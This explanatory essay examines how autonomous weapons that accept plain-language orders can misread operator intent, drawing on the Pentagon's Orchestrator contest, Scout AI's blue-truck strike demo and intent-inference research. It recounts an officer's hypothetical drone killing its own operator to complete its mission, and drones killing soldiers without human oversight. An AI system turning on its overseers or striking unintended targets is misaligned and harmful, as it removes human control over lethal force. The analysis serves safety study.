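# How an autonomous weapon can misread its operator's order, and what follows when it acts on the misreading

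## From a spoken order to a lethal action

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The operator is whoever gives the weapon its order, including a commander who does so directly. Flying drones, robot boats, armed ground vehicles and some missiles can all be autonomous weapons, because the term refers to how the target is selected, whatever the weapon's shape. A remotely piloted weapon may look identical, but its pilot, who may be in another country, still watches the video, picks the target and releases the missile. The operator of an autonomous weapon makes the last human choice earlier and in more general terms.

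An autonomous weapon has to turn a general order into specific actions, so it needs some account of what the operator wants. Soldiers have always filled gaps in their orders by using what the military calls commander's intent, the stated purpose of an operation and the result wanted. A platoon ordered to hold a bridge until a relief column has crossed will not blow it up, even though nobody told it not to. The platoon must also follow the rules of engagement, standing orders on when, where and against whom it may use force, whether or not the day's order mentions them. Orders between soldiers can be short because the stated purpose and the standing rules supply much of what the orders leave out. A machine that takes orders in words receives only the short order, and must work out from it and its context what the operator wants done, a task known as intent inference. If it infers wrongly,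 it can kill someone the operator never meant to harm, even when every component works as designed.

The US Defense Department uses the term "unintended engagement" for force that harms people or objects the operators did not intend to target, whatever the cause. Its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes it. The word "appropriate" could cover judgment exercised while composing an order or in the second before a warhead goes off, and a machine can misread the order at any point in between.

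### Pointing, searching and telling

The size of that room depends on how the operator gives the order.

An operator can select a target on a screen. In a US experiment on 8 January 2026, the first under the name Swarm Forge, a leader drone and three expendable attack drones struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator of the Pentagon's video credits the leader drone with identifying the targets. But Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* reports that, according to Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the swarm, one human operator designated the targets and left the details to the AI. If so, the drones could still fly badly or lose sight of a tank, but they did not have to work out which tanks the operator meant.

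An operator can also set a target type, a search area and a time limit in advance, such as any tank inside a marked box for the next two hours, without knowing whether a tank is there. Some Ukrainian crews do something similar with small swarms, marking a zone in which the drones then look for enemy positions. The machine classifies the objects in view and can mistake a tractor for a tank. That is an error of recognition, because the instruction had only one possible reading: the operator chose the target type from a list that engineers had fixed.

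The operator can also state a goal in plain language. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* contrasts a typed command to move forward ten metres with a spoken order to find the red vehicle. The typed command specifies the machine's action, while the spoken order specifies only a result and leaves the machine to choose the route, the sensors and whether to send other drones ahead as scouts. Large language models, AI models trained on text that can turn plain-language orders into plans or machine instructions, have made such orders practical. In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, Freestone argues that natural language is the crucial bottleneck for the safety and reliability of AI agents, meaning software that plans and carries out its own steps towards a goal. Natural language evolved to serve bands of early humans and, unlike programming languages,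 was not designed for instructing computers.

Researchers quoted by Defense One (2026) say that a "waypoint-following drone cannot misinterpret an instruction" but an agentic system can, and that existing governance frameworks have no mechanism for detecting or measuring such failures. If an operator types the wrong coordinates, the waypoint drone flies to the wrong place, but it has followed its instruction exactly rather than misread it.

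In practice the methods overlap. Naming a vehicle already marked on the screen is little different from clicking on it. But an operator who orders the destruction of a vehicle that nobody has yet found has chosen only a description, and the machine must find its referent, the object that fits the description. This makes no practical difference if only one vehicle fits. If two fit, the machine selects the target and is then an autonomous weapon by the definition above, however specific the order sounded to the operator.

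### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The United States is now funding plain-language command on a large scale. On 13 January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) and the Navy opened a prize contest worth up to $100 million for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that turns one operator's order into tasks for several uncrewed vehicles. DIU is the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, and DAWG is a new organisation under US Special Operations Command. DIU's launch notice, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), describes technology that translates a commander's intent, from voice, text or touch, "into machine execution". In the notice, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then DAWG's director, said that people should be able to command machines as they already command each other, in plain language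 that expresses the effects, constraints, timing and priorities they want.

The practical motive for an orchestrator is to save labour. According to Breaking Defense, each drone today needs at least one trained person to direct it by remote control for all but the most basic tasks. An orchestrator would let one service member without special training direct a formation of aircraft, boats and ground vehicles.

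DIU's guidance to companies includes some sample orders. One of them, "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", specifies a formation, and any competent program can check whether it has complied. Another tells the vehicles to hold position, conserve battery and wait for further tasking "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The machine has to decide what counts as a threat. It also has to decide what to do once one has crossed, because the operator has told it only when to stop waiting. A human sentry would work that out from the rules of engagement and the purpose of the watch. The software may have to do so alone, because DIU requires an orchestrator that works under intermittent communications, and perhaps one day with no outside connection at all. DIU also wants the display to show operators when they have lost contact, "preventing false assumptions of control".

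The available descriptions only outline how far the contest goes towards killing. Its five phases begin with software alone. DroneDJ (2026) quotes the Pentagon's names for some of the later work: "target-related awareness and sharing", and eventually "launch to termination". The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* interprets the Pentagon's description as including target acquisition and, eventually, engagement. In the launch notice, Michael Dodd, DIU's acting deputy director, promises that the new layer "will directly impact the lethality and effectiveness" of the vehicles.

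OpenAI is reportedly taking part in the contest through the defence contractor Applied Intuition. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' voice commands into digital instructions for the drones, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or hold targeting authority. The Decoder notes that several defence officials favour the same limit for all generative AI. Elon Musk's SpaceX and xAI, however, are reportedly working across the entire project. Google's submission also succeeded, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to records cited in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

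Confining a language model to translating orders keeps it from steering a drone or releasing a weapon, but does much less to stop a misreading from changing which target the weapon hits. If a commander describes one building and the model passes on the coordinates of another, the software downstream receives a well-formed instruction with no visible error. The better that software works, the more reliably it will strike the wrong building.

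DIU had planned about six months of testing. On 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, the Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) announced that it had "advanced" the programme and would publish the results when the contest ends (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). Companies that fail a round drop out. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, evaluators test each entry live and consider whether it reduces the operator's workload and can integrate a range of vehicles. Neither criterion covers how often an entry misunderstands its operator, though the evaluators may well measure this without announcing it.

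### The blue truck

In February 2026, Scout AI, a Californian start-up founded in 2024, released a film of its Fury Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator carrying out a strike order from start to finish at a closed test site in central California. The order, as reported in the press, was to destroy the blue truck 500 metres east of the airfield and send confirmation.

Jacobs traces the command's path in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*. Someone entered the command into Fury. An AI model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) planned the mission and divided it among smaller models of around 10 billion parameters, which ran on board a ground vehicle and the drones it carried. Each smaller model sent sub-commands to the software that drives or flies its machine. The ground vehicle drove to a waypoint and released the drones,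 which headed for the truck. One drone received what Jacobs calls "computational clearance" and set off an explosive charge on impact.

According to the company's press release, Scout AI (2026), the large model gives each vehicle its task in natural language. It also reads each vehicle's technical documentation and writes structured instructions in the format that the vehicle's software accepts. The commander's sentence therefore passes through at least two stages of interpretation. The large model turns it into a plan and new sentences, and a smaller model turns those sentences into movement. If the large model drops a detail, the smaller model cannot recover it.

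An engineer need not have written any code that defines a blue truck. Fury is a vision-language-action model. Flaherty explains in *Swarm control* that such a model takes in video of the robot's surroundings and a text instruction, and directly outputs commands for the robot to execute. Its developers start with a model of images and text, then train it further on examples that pair language with video and with readings from the robot. Whatever grasp it has of "truck" comes from that training.

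After one drone identified the target vehicle, Fury redirected the others and adjusted their tasks. One drone attacked while another kept watch and produced a report, according to NextGen Defense. The mission ended with a damage assessment, and the commander had the confirmation.

The target was an unarmed truck that the company used for testing, and Scout AI expects to need at least another year of development before the system is ready to deploy. This account is based on the company's film and press release, and on journalists who worked from them or interviewed its executives. These sources don't fully agree, since Scout AI describes one ground vehicle and NextGen Defense describes several. The company chose to publish this one filmed success, which shows that the chain can work but not how often it fails. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whom Jacobs cites, says it is difficult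 to verify that such models behave reliably.

The reports also differ on what part a person played in the strike. Scout AI states that Fury builds a plan and submits it to the commander for approval before executing it, and Tampa Free Press' *One Voice, Many Machines* also says that a human gives approval. NextGen Defense mentions no human approval and writes that Fury verifies the plan. Jacobs mentions no approval either, and writes that the system carried out the kill sequence "without real-time human intervention".

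Most of this can be reconciled if a person approved the plan and then nobody intervened, which is probably what happened. But by the company's account, the drones identified the truck after the plan was already under way, so the commander had approved destroying a blue truck in a certain place. The vehicle the drones then found may not have been the one the commander had in mind, and the press release does not describe a second approval at that point. It refers to keeping a human "in the loop for supervision". Such supervision stops a mistaken strike only if, in the seconds that remain, the supervisor notices the mistake and can reach the drone.

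### What the machine has to settle

The order was easy to carry out at the test site because the company had put the truck there for the machine to find. Given the same order at a real airfield, the machine would have to determine several things before it could properly release a weapon.

The system has to interpret the words of the order. "Destroy" may mean burning the truck out or just stopping it from driving away. "500 metres east of the airfield" gives no starting point, and an airfield can be more than two kilometres long, so measuring from the control tower and measuring from the eastern fence can lead to different fields. "Send confirmation" could mean sending a damage assessment afterwards, which is what the commander in the demonstration received, or reporting that the drones have found the truck while there is still time to call them off.

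If the order is to attack the blue truck 500 metres away, the weapon has to identify which truck the operator means. There may be two blue trucks, or a blue one at 800 metres and a grey one at exactly 500. Dust and evening light also change which objects a camera records as blue.

The commander also left some limits unstated. The order does not cover mechanics who may be working beside the truck, or what to do if the truck drives off and parks outside a clinic. Jacobs reports that Scout AI's co-founder Collin Otis says the software is designed to operate under defined rules of engagement. Those rules would supply some of the missing limits, but the machine would still have to identify which rule applies to the scene in front of it.

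Once the machine has chosen the best interpretation of its order, it must decide whether that interpretation is good enough to act on. A drone that has moderate confidence it has found the right truck could ask its operator, wait or strike, but if the radio is jammed, it can only wait or strike.

The machine makes an intent error when it gets one of these wrong and acts on a goal, target or limit that the operator did not mean. This differs from a software bug, which is a fault that makes a program depart from its specification, the explicit statement of what the system is to do. It also differs from an unintended engagement, and either can happen without the other. A machine that searches the wrong field and finds nothing has made an intent error but harmed nobody. If jamming throws a drone off course and it falls on a house, the department would have an unintended engagement, even though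 the machine had interpreted its order correctly. If a commander orders the destruction of a blue truck, believing that it carries ammunition when it carries bread, and the machine destroys that truck, the terrible mistake is the commander's, because the machine carried out the order as the commander meant it.

### Deaths so far

In the best-known story of a machine killing through a perverse reading of its goal, a drone ordered to find and destroy targets kills its own operator so that it can carry out the order more effectively. Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force described this scenario in 2023. The Air Force quickly denied having run it, and Hamilton explained that it had been a thought exercise. According to Stratton and Kehrt, he added that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He may be right, but one officer's judgment that something could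 happen is not evidence that it has.

Autonomous drones appear to have killed people. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026) describes a secret Ukrainian test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier, in which drones without human oversight targeted and killed Russian soldiers. The entry, which comes from a monitor of AI incidents and has an AI-generated summary, labels this the first confirmed case of AI systems causing deaths in combat. Nothing in the entry suggests that the drones had misread an order, or that anyone had given them one in plain language.

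So neither Hamilton's story nor the Ukrainian test is a confirmed case of a misread plain-language order causing a death, and the published accounts of Fury and the Orchestrator contest describe no such death either. This is far from proof that none has occurred. The Ukrainian test stayed secret for about two years even though it succeeded, and an army would have more reason to keep quiet if its drone had misunderstood its orders and killed the wrong person.

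## Why a program without bugs can still kill the wrong person

If a drone that takes orders in words killed the wrong person, investigators would probably look first for a software fault. They might find none, because the drone had followed a wrong plan exactly.

### From the operator's wish to the machine's action

When a machine acts on an order, what the operator wants, what the operator says, what the machine takes as its specification, and what the machine does can all differ. The specification is the plan that the machine draws up from the order, with a target description, a place and some limits. A software bug makes the machine act differently from its specification, while an intent error is a mismatch between the specification and what the operator wants.

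An intent error can occur whether or not the operator's words are at fault. If a tired commander says "west" but means "east", a machine that goes west has understood the words but still made an intent error, because it is pursuing a target the commander did not mean. A good human subordinate would see that there is only a lake to the west and check with the commander. Whether a machine follows the words of an order is therefore a poor test of whether it has understood the order.

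The order in the Californian demonstration was to destroy the blue truck 500 metres east of the airfield. A weapon given this order can destroy the wrong vehicle in several ways.

Suppose the plan correctly calls for a search 500 metres from the eastern fence, but a navigation routine treats metres as feet. The drone searches about 150 metres out, finds a different blue truck and hits it. An engineer can trace this bug to the navigation routine by comparing the distance in the plan with the shorter one in the flight log.

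The plan can also be right and the code can do what its programmers wrote, but the vision model labels a green horsebox as a blue truck. This sensor misclassification also makes the weapon's action differ from its specification, although no line of code is faulty. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a real case from October 2020, when an executive of a military sensor company presented a targeting algorithm that could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The video marked a tree and a person walking in a parking lot as identical targets. Testers can measure how often this happens by showing the model thousands of pictures whose contents they already know.

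An enemy who has broken into the radio link could also send an order in the commander's name, directing the drone to the commander's own fuel lorry. Better understanding of language would not help, because the drone already interprets the forged order as the enemy meant it. It needs a way to verify who sent an order.

The last case is an intent error. The commander means 500 metres from the eastern fence, but the language model measures from the control tower and writes the resulting coordinates into the plan. A caterer's blue truck is parked there. The drone flies to the coordinates in the plan, its camera correctly recognises a blue truck, and the commander receives confirmation that the blue truck is destroyed.

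A specification has to be definite enough for somebody to compare it with the machine's behaviour. If the engineers had required the software to carry out the operator's intent, measuring from the tower would violate that requirement, and one could call this a bug too. But the requirement would be useless to anyone who has to check the software, because it leaves open where to measure from.

The distinction is also harder to apply when the machine produces no plan that people can read. Engineers can store and inspect the structured instructions that Fury's large model writes, but a smaller model that turns words directly into movement may leave no such record. An investigator would then have to guess from the flight path whether the model had misunderstood its instruction or carried it out badly.

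### What testers cannot check

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification describes what people need. Verification does not catch an intent error. Software that compares the drone's position with its plan will report no deviation, because the drone is following the plan.

Validating the weapon's plan requires a correct answer to compare it with. Software testers call the source of that answer an "oracle", and the difficulty of testing without one is the "oracle problem". For navigation software, a surveyor can supply the answer by measuring where the waypoint is. For an order in words, the correct answer is what the operator wanted, but the log normally records only what the operator said. Investigators can ask the operator afterwards. However, an operator who has just learned that the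 strike killed a caterer has a strong motive to remember the order as clearer than it was.

Testers can partly get around this by recording the intention first. They could assign an officer a particular truck, write down its position where the machine cannot read it, let the officer order the attack in their own words, and compare the machine's plan with the record. Any military buying such a weapon should demand these tests. However, the tests would measure the error rate only for orders that resemble the ones tested, and only where the officer has a definite intention. A commander in battle may never have considered whether the truck still counts as a target once its crew has abandoned it, and then there is no intention to compare with the machine's plan.

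Testers can run some checks without knowing the correct answer. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes questions for finding failures where people and autonomous systems work together. Two of them are how constant the system's response is when it receives the same input repeatedly, and how much the output changes after a small change to the input. A tester could give the machine the order with "500 metres" and again with "half a kilometre". If the machine picks two different fields, at least one plan is wrong, whatever the operator meant. But a model that always measures from the control tower would pass this test even if the operator meant a different starting point. Larwood and colleagues also ask how likely the system is to produce an "acceptable" response, but to judge that for a strike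 order, testers need to know what the operator intended.

A misread order is also hard to notice while the machine is carrying it out, because the machine looks competent. This is partly true of bugs as well. NASA (2023) compiled 55 high-impact software failures in aerospace and found that software was much more likely to produce wrong output than no output. Programmers can catch some wrong output, such as an altitude below ground level, by adding checks that reject impossible values. Those checks would accept a point 500 metres from a control tower, because it is a possible location. A supervisor watching the video would see a drone closing steadily on a blue truck, as the order had led them to expect.

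Popular Science points out that if testing has shown that a targeting camera may mistake trees for people, soldiers can watch for that error in battle. But they may have no reason to suspect an error that never came up in testing until after the weapon has fired.

The error is also hard to reproduce. The misreading at the airfield depended on the wording of the order, the distance between the tower and the fence, and the position of a second blue truck. At an airfield whose tower stands beside its eastern fence, the same model would have sent the drone to the right truck, and nobody would have discovered the flaw. Language models also produce deliberately randomised outputs, so an investigator who replays the same order in the same scene may get a correct plan. Some bugs, especially those that depend on timing, are hard to reproduce too, but a programmer who finds one can usually repair it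 and show that the repair works. Developers who retrain a model after one misreading can be much less sure that it will interpret the next unfamiliar phrase correctly.

### One misreading across a fleet

When eight American F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific, their onboard computer systems all shut down, and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016), then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives this as an example of an interaction with the environment that testing had not revealed. The incident also shows how identical machines can fail together. Scharre argues that a flaw in one autonomous weapon is likely to exist in every other weapon of that type. Thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way.

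Engineers call this a common mode failure. In *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp of Britain's defence science laboratory explain why software is particularly susceptible to it. They surveyed academic research, existing standards and past civil aircraft programmes, and found that engineers recognised the problem but had no preferred way of protecting against it.

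An orchestrator can spread a misread order across many vehicles at once. If it misreads "east of the airfield" and then assigns tasks to ten drones, all ten search the wrong field. The drones can check each other's identification of the truck, but they all check it against the same wrong coordinates.

The same model can also misread different operators' orders in the same way. A model that tends to measure from control towers will misread the order wherever an operator uses that phrase and the difference matters. Each unit might see the error once and blame bad luck. Only someone who collected reports from many units would notice the pattern.

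An ambiguous order can also mislead a whole company of soldiers, but if two sergeants interpret it differently, they are likely to argue, which exposes the ambiguity before anyone fires. A military could try to reproduce this by having a second model, from another manufacturer, interpret each order independently. That would probably catch some errors, but it is uncertain how many. Programs that separate teams wrote from the same specification have tended to fail together more often than chance would predict, and language models trained on much the same text may also interpret orders in similar ways.

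The harm from a shared misreading depends on how much the machines can attack before somebody stops them, which Scharre calls damage potential. He compares two weapons that hunt for radars. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours but destroys itself on its target, so a malfunctioning Harpy hits at most one wrong object. A hypothetical reusable drone with the same sensor could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles. Both examples assume a targeting failure, but the same limits apply to an intent error. Ten Harpies sent to the wrong valley can hit up to ten wrong objects, while ten reusable drones carrying four missiles each can hit up to forty.

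### Wrong requirements are an old problem

A safety engineer could fairly object that none of this is new. Software has often caused accidents by following a wrong specification exactly. Engineers have studied errors in requirements, the individual statements in a specification, for decades.

The best-known figures come from Robyn Lutz's 1993 study of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo, summarised by acolyer (2017) in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*. Lutz examined software errors found during integration and system testing, and classified 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related, meaning that they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. She traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake that caused it, and then to the weakness in the development process that had made the mistake likely.

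In about half of the safety-related faults (52 percent on Voyager and 47 percent on Galileo), a function was present but did not behave as the requirements demanded. Those are bugs by the definition used here, but their main human cause was that developers had failed to recognise or understand the requirements. Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind. Lutz concluded that safety-related errors tended to originate in inadequate requirements, whereas other errors came more often from the design phase.

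Her findings make it harder to distinguish a bug from an intent error. A programmer who misreads a requirement and codes the wrong behaviour makes much the same mistake as a language model that misreads an order and plans the wrong strike. We call the programmer's mistake a bug only because the requirement was already written down, so someone could check the program against it.

Later reviews reached similar conclusions. NASA (2013) reports that most of the 130 root causes in a review of spacecraft software stemmed from inadequate understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, not from coding errors. In NASA's later collection of 55 failures, 40 percent of the errors came from absent code, a category that includes missing requirements and an inability to handle unanticipated situations. Only 18 percent of the incidents fell within the software discipline.

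Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has studied this problem for decades. *Completeness, robustness, and safety in real-time software requirements specification* (Jaffe and Leveson, 1989) treated gaps in requirements as a safety problem. In 1991 she listed assumptions about control systems that are often false, including that the specification is correct and that engineers can specify the right behaviour for all possible circumstances. An engineer who had read that list would expect cases like the caterer's truck. In a later paper on spacecraft accidents, Leveson noted that several accident reports implicated the software, but that, for no known reason, investigators never examined how it was developed.

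ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers dangers that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has malfunctioned. It calls its subject the "safety of the intended functionality". A car can be dangerous in this way because its camera cannot make out a pedestrian against a low sun, for example, or because its specification omitted a situation that it may meet on the road. Manufacturers have to look for the conditions that trigger such behaviour, including ones nobody has yet thought of, and show before release that the remaining risk is acceptable.

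Early self-driving cars show why such a standard is needed. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, cites a study in which these cars were five times more likely than conventional vehicles to be in a crash, yet were never at fault. They strictly obeyed the rules of the road but did not anticipate bad driving by humans.

### How much is new

The reply to the safety engineer is that a machine that interprets orders writes a new specification for every order, seconds before acting on it, and its engineers never see it. The errors Lutz studied surfaced in testing, before the software was in use, because there was a document to review and time to do it. Her recommendations also depend on having both. She advises developers to identify hazards early, supplement natural language with formal specification, and tell other teams when a requirement changes.

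The number of specifications also rises. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an army gives 200 orders a day and a model misreads one in a thousand. The model would then act on a wrong specification about once every five days. No review board could examine 200 new specifications a day with the care that NASA gives to a spacecraft.

This reply is good, but it overstates the contrast in two ways. First, engineers do not finish writing requirements before a system is used. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) shows that developers of complex or embedded systems, including spacecraft, keep discovering requirements during and after deployment. Second, the commander can review the machine's specification if each plan needs the commander's approval before the machine acts, as Scout AI says happens with Fury. If the screen shows a circle drawn around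 the control tower, the commander may see at once that the machine has measured from the wrong place. The commander has to review the plan quickly and under pressure, but is also the only person who knows the right answer, an advantage that NASA's reviewers seldom had.

Engineers can also put much of the machine's behaviour through ordinary review. They can require in advance that the software prompt the operator to specify which part of the airfield is meant, or withhold fire when two vehicles fit the description. If they forget to, that is a missing requirement of the kind Lutz counted. Because an order is incoming data, failing to check it would fit her category of software that omits a necessary operation, often a check on whether incoming data are reasonable.

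Intent errors are therefore requirements errors, a familiar kind of accident, but they arise during the operation rather than during development, so review before release can cover the machine's general rules for interpreting orders but not its interpretation of a particular order. Somebody has to check that interpretation in the field or accept the risk of not checking it. ISO 21448 applies to weapons only in part. Its method of searching for dangerous conditions would suit a machine that takes orders, but the standard was written for cars, which have roughly the same job every day, and a weapon's tester cannot list in advance everything that commanders will ask of it.

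### Where accident studies would put a misread order

Studies of accidents with autonomous weapons define failure broadly enough to include intent errors. Scharre says an autonomous system fails when it "no longer is behaving in accordance with human operator intention", whatever the reason. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, adopts the US Defense Department's 2012 definition, under which a system fails if it cannot perform "as intended or designed". A drone that destroys the caterer's truck has failed under this definition because it did not perform as intended, even though it performed as designed.

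Their lists of causes are narrower. Scharre's includes malfunctions and bugs, unexpected interactions between components, surprises in the environment, hacking and human error. The Pentagon definition adds jamming, decoys and failures of human-machine interaction. A UNIDIR chart, based on an April 2016 meeting of experts, also includes poor training, cultural biases and a change after launch in the circumstances that had justified lethal force. None of these lists includes a machine misunderstanding an order. The closest entry is failures of human-machine interaction, which could equally refer to a design problem such as a badly placed button.

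The reason is probably when these works were written. Scharre was writing about weapons that select targets "according to pre-programmed criteria written by humans", and such a weapon is not given a sentence it could misunderstand. UNIDIR came closer by citing AI researchers who count a wrongly specified objective among the causes of machine-learning accidents, although there the engineers specify the objective. It also observed that autonomous systems may take part in setting their own immediate goals, which describes rather well what an orchestrator does with an order, but it did not consider orders in words.

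More recent work has not filled the gap. A later study from the same institute, by Arthur Holland Michel, concerns failures that come from data. In UNIDIR's announcement, Holland Michel says the ways autonomous systems fail are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". An order is also data, but the examples in Popular Science's account of the study involve sensors and false signals. Larwood and colleagues discuss failures that pass from the human to the machine, but their cases are operators who rely on a system they do not understand, or who stop using it. They do not discuss a system that misunderstands its operator. *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) draws lessons for weapons from four general types of self-driving car crash in San Francisco, the first of which is missed detections. Cars are a limited guide to misread orders,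 because a passenger who enters an address leaves little to interpret.

CNA instead recommends that governments focus on the outcome, which it calls inadvertent engagement, whatever its cause, which includes misread orders. But CNA's evidence, drawn from recent American wars, mostly concerns perception. About half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. Friendly fire accounted for 17 percent of US casualties in the major combat operations in Iraq in 2003, during which a Patriot missile battery also shot down a US Navy aircraft. A human at the trigger can therefore still kill the wrong person, but these figures do not measure how often soldiers misunderstand their orders, so they cannot serve as a baseline for machines that misunderstand theirs.

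CNA also found that international forces in Afghanistan reduced civilian casualties from 2009 by moving decisions from the heat of the moment to the planning stage, for instance by studying normal civilian life in an area before an operation. This did no apparent harm to the mission. An order given in advance to an autonomous weapon also moves the human decision earlier, but if the order is a single sentence, the machine has to do much of the planning that made the Afghan measures work.

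Accident investigators have no category for misread orders, so they will probably file them under human error or human-machine interaction, and nobody will know how common they are. Counting them would also require a record, made before each strike, of what the operator meant.

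## How a machine infers what its operator wants

Researchers who build machines that infer intent often start from Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The rule helps explain where a misreading can come from, even in a machine that does not use it.

### Two blue trucks

Suppose a commander's drones, sent to destroy the blue truck 500 metres east of the airfield, find two: one 500 metres from the eastern fence, and the caterer's, 500 metres from the control tower. Let g stand for a goal the commander might have, u for the words of the order, and c for the context, such as the map, earlier orders and the purpose of the operation. Bayes' rule gives:

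P(g | u, c) ∝ P(u | g, c) × P(g | c)

The term on the left is the probability that the commander has goal g, given the words and the context. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The machine multiplies the two terms on the right for each candidate goal, then scales the results so that they add up to one.

P(g | c) is the prior probability, or how likely goal g was before the commander spoke. If intelligence reports describe ammunition arriving near the fence, the truck there starts with a higher prior. P(u | g, c) is the likelihood, or the chance that the commander would have used these words if g were the goal. The likelihood can be low even when the words fit the object. A blue fuel tanker fits "the blue truck" well enough, but a commander who wanted it destroyed would probably have called it the tanker.

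The following numbers are invented. The truck by the fence has a prior of 0.7 and the caterer's truck 0.3. Commanders in this army measure from the tower slightly more often than from the fence, so the chance of this description is 0.5 for the truck by the fence and 0.6 for the caterer's. The products are 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, which add up to 0.53. The posterior probability of the truck by the fence is 0.35 / 0.53, or about 0.66. Real likelihoods would be far smaller, because there are thousands of ways to phrase an order, but only their ratio matters, so 0.005 and 0.006 would give the same answer.

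The words have hardly helped here. They slightly favour the caterer's truck, and the machine prefers the other one only because of the context. Suppose better intelligence raises the prior for the truck by the fence to 0.9 and lowers the other to 0.1. The products become 0.45 and 0.06, and the favoured truck reaches 0.45 / 0.51, or about 0.88. That still leaves roughly one chance in eight that the commander meant the other truck. (How sure a weapon should be before it fires is a separate question.)

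A more specific description would better identify the intended truck. If only the truck by the fence has a white roof, and the commander mentions the roof, the likelihood of that description might be 0.3 if the commander means that truck and 0.01 otherwise. With the original priors of 0.7 and 0.3, the probability that the commander means the truck by the fence is then about 0.99.

The calculation also depends on the list of candidates, because it divides all the probability among the goals on that list. If the commander means a third truck that is not on the list because it is hidden under camouflage netting, the machine will still give the truck by the fence a probability of 0.66. If there is a one-in-five chance that the intended truck is missing from the list, the figure should be about 0.53.

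### Working backwards from behaviour

People also reveal what they want by what they do. Engineers often give a machine its goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns scores to situations or actions, and the machine looks for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning, which *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces to work by Stuart Russell in 1998, instead starts with a person's behaviour and looks for the scores that would explain it. If a supply driver takes the long road round a village every morning, the software infers that driving through the village has a low score for that driver.

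Here too, the software needs a likelihood, the chance that a person with certain goals would act in a certain way. Researchers commonly assume that people are "noisily rational", so that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the total reward the action can lead to and β describes how erratic the person is. The person almost always takes the best action when β is close to zero, and acts almost at random when β is very large.

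*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this reasoning to goals that an engineer has written down. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function that covers grass, dirt and the target. The robot then comes across lava, which she never thought about, and may drive into it if it takes her reward function literally.

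Their remedy is to treat the written reward function as evidence about what Alice wants. She tested it only in places without lava, where a penalty for lava would not have changed the robot's behaviour, so the robot can't infer from the missing penalty whether she minds lava. It infers a range of reward functions that Alice might have meant and plans for the worst of them, which keeps it off the lava. In simulations this robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written function, even without a way to recognise lava, although it performed worse when a classifier had already labelled every patch of ground as dirt, grass or target.

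A machine can read an order in the same way. If a commander wrote the order before refugees reached the road, the lack of any mention of them is no sign that the commander accepts their deaths. But a machine that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, including things its designer would have welcomed, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the machine would need to ask the designer follow-up questions. A year later, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues built a version that does this, described in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018). It asks the designer to compare reward functions, choosing the comparisons that should reveal most about what the designer wants. It substantially outperformed the original in test environments.

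Language-guided inverse planning infers a person's goal from both their behaviour and their words. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, tested it in a puzzle where a person and a robot fetch keys, unlock doors and collect a gem. The person might ask for "the red key" when there are three. The software gives each gem the person could be after the same prior probability. For each gem, it makes a joint plan for the person and the robot, then calculates how probable the person's movements so far would be under that plan. A language model estimates how probable the request would be. Multiplying these gives a probability for each gem, and the robot takes the action with the lowest expected cost across all of them.

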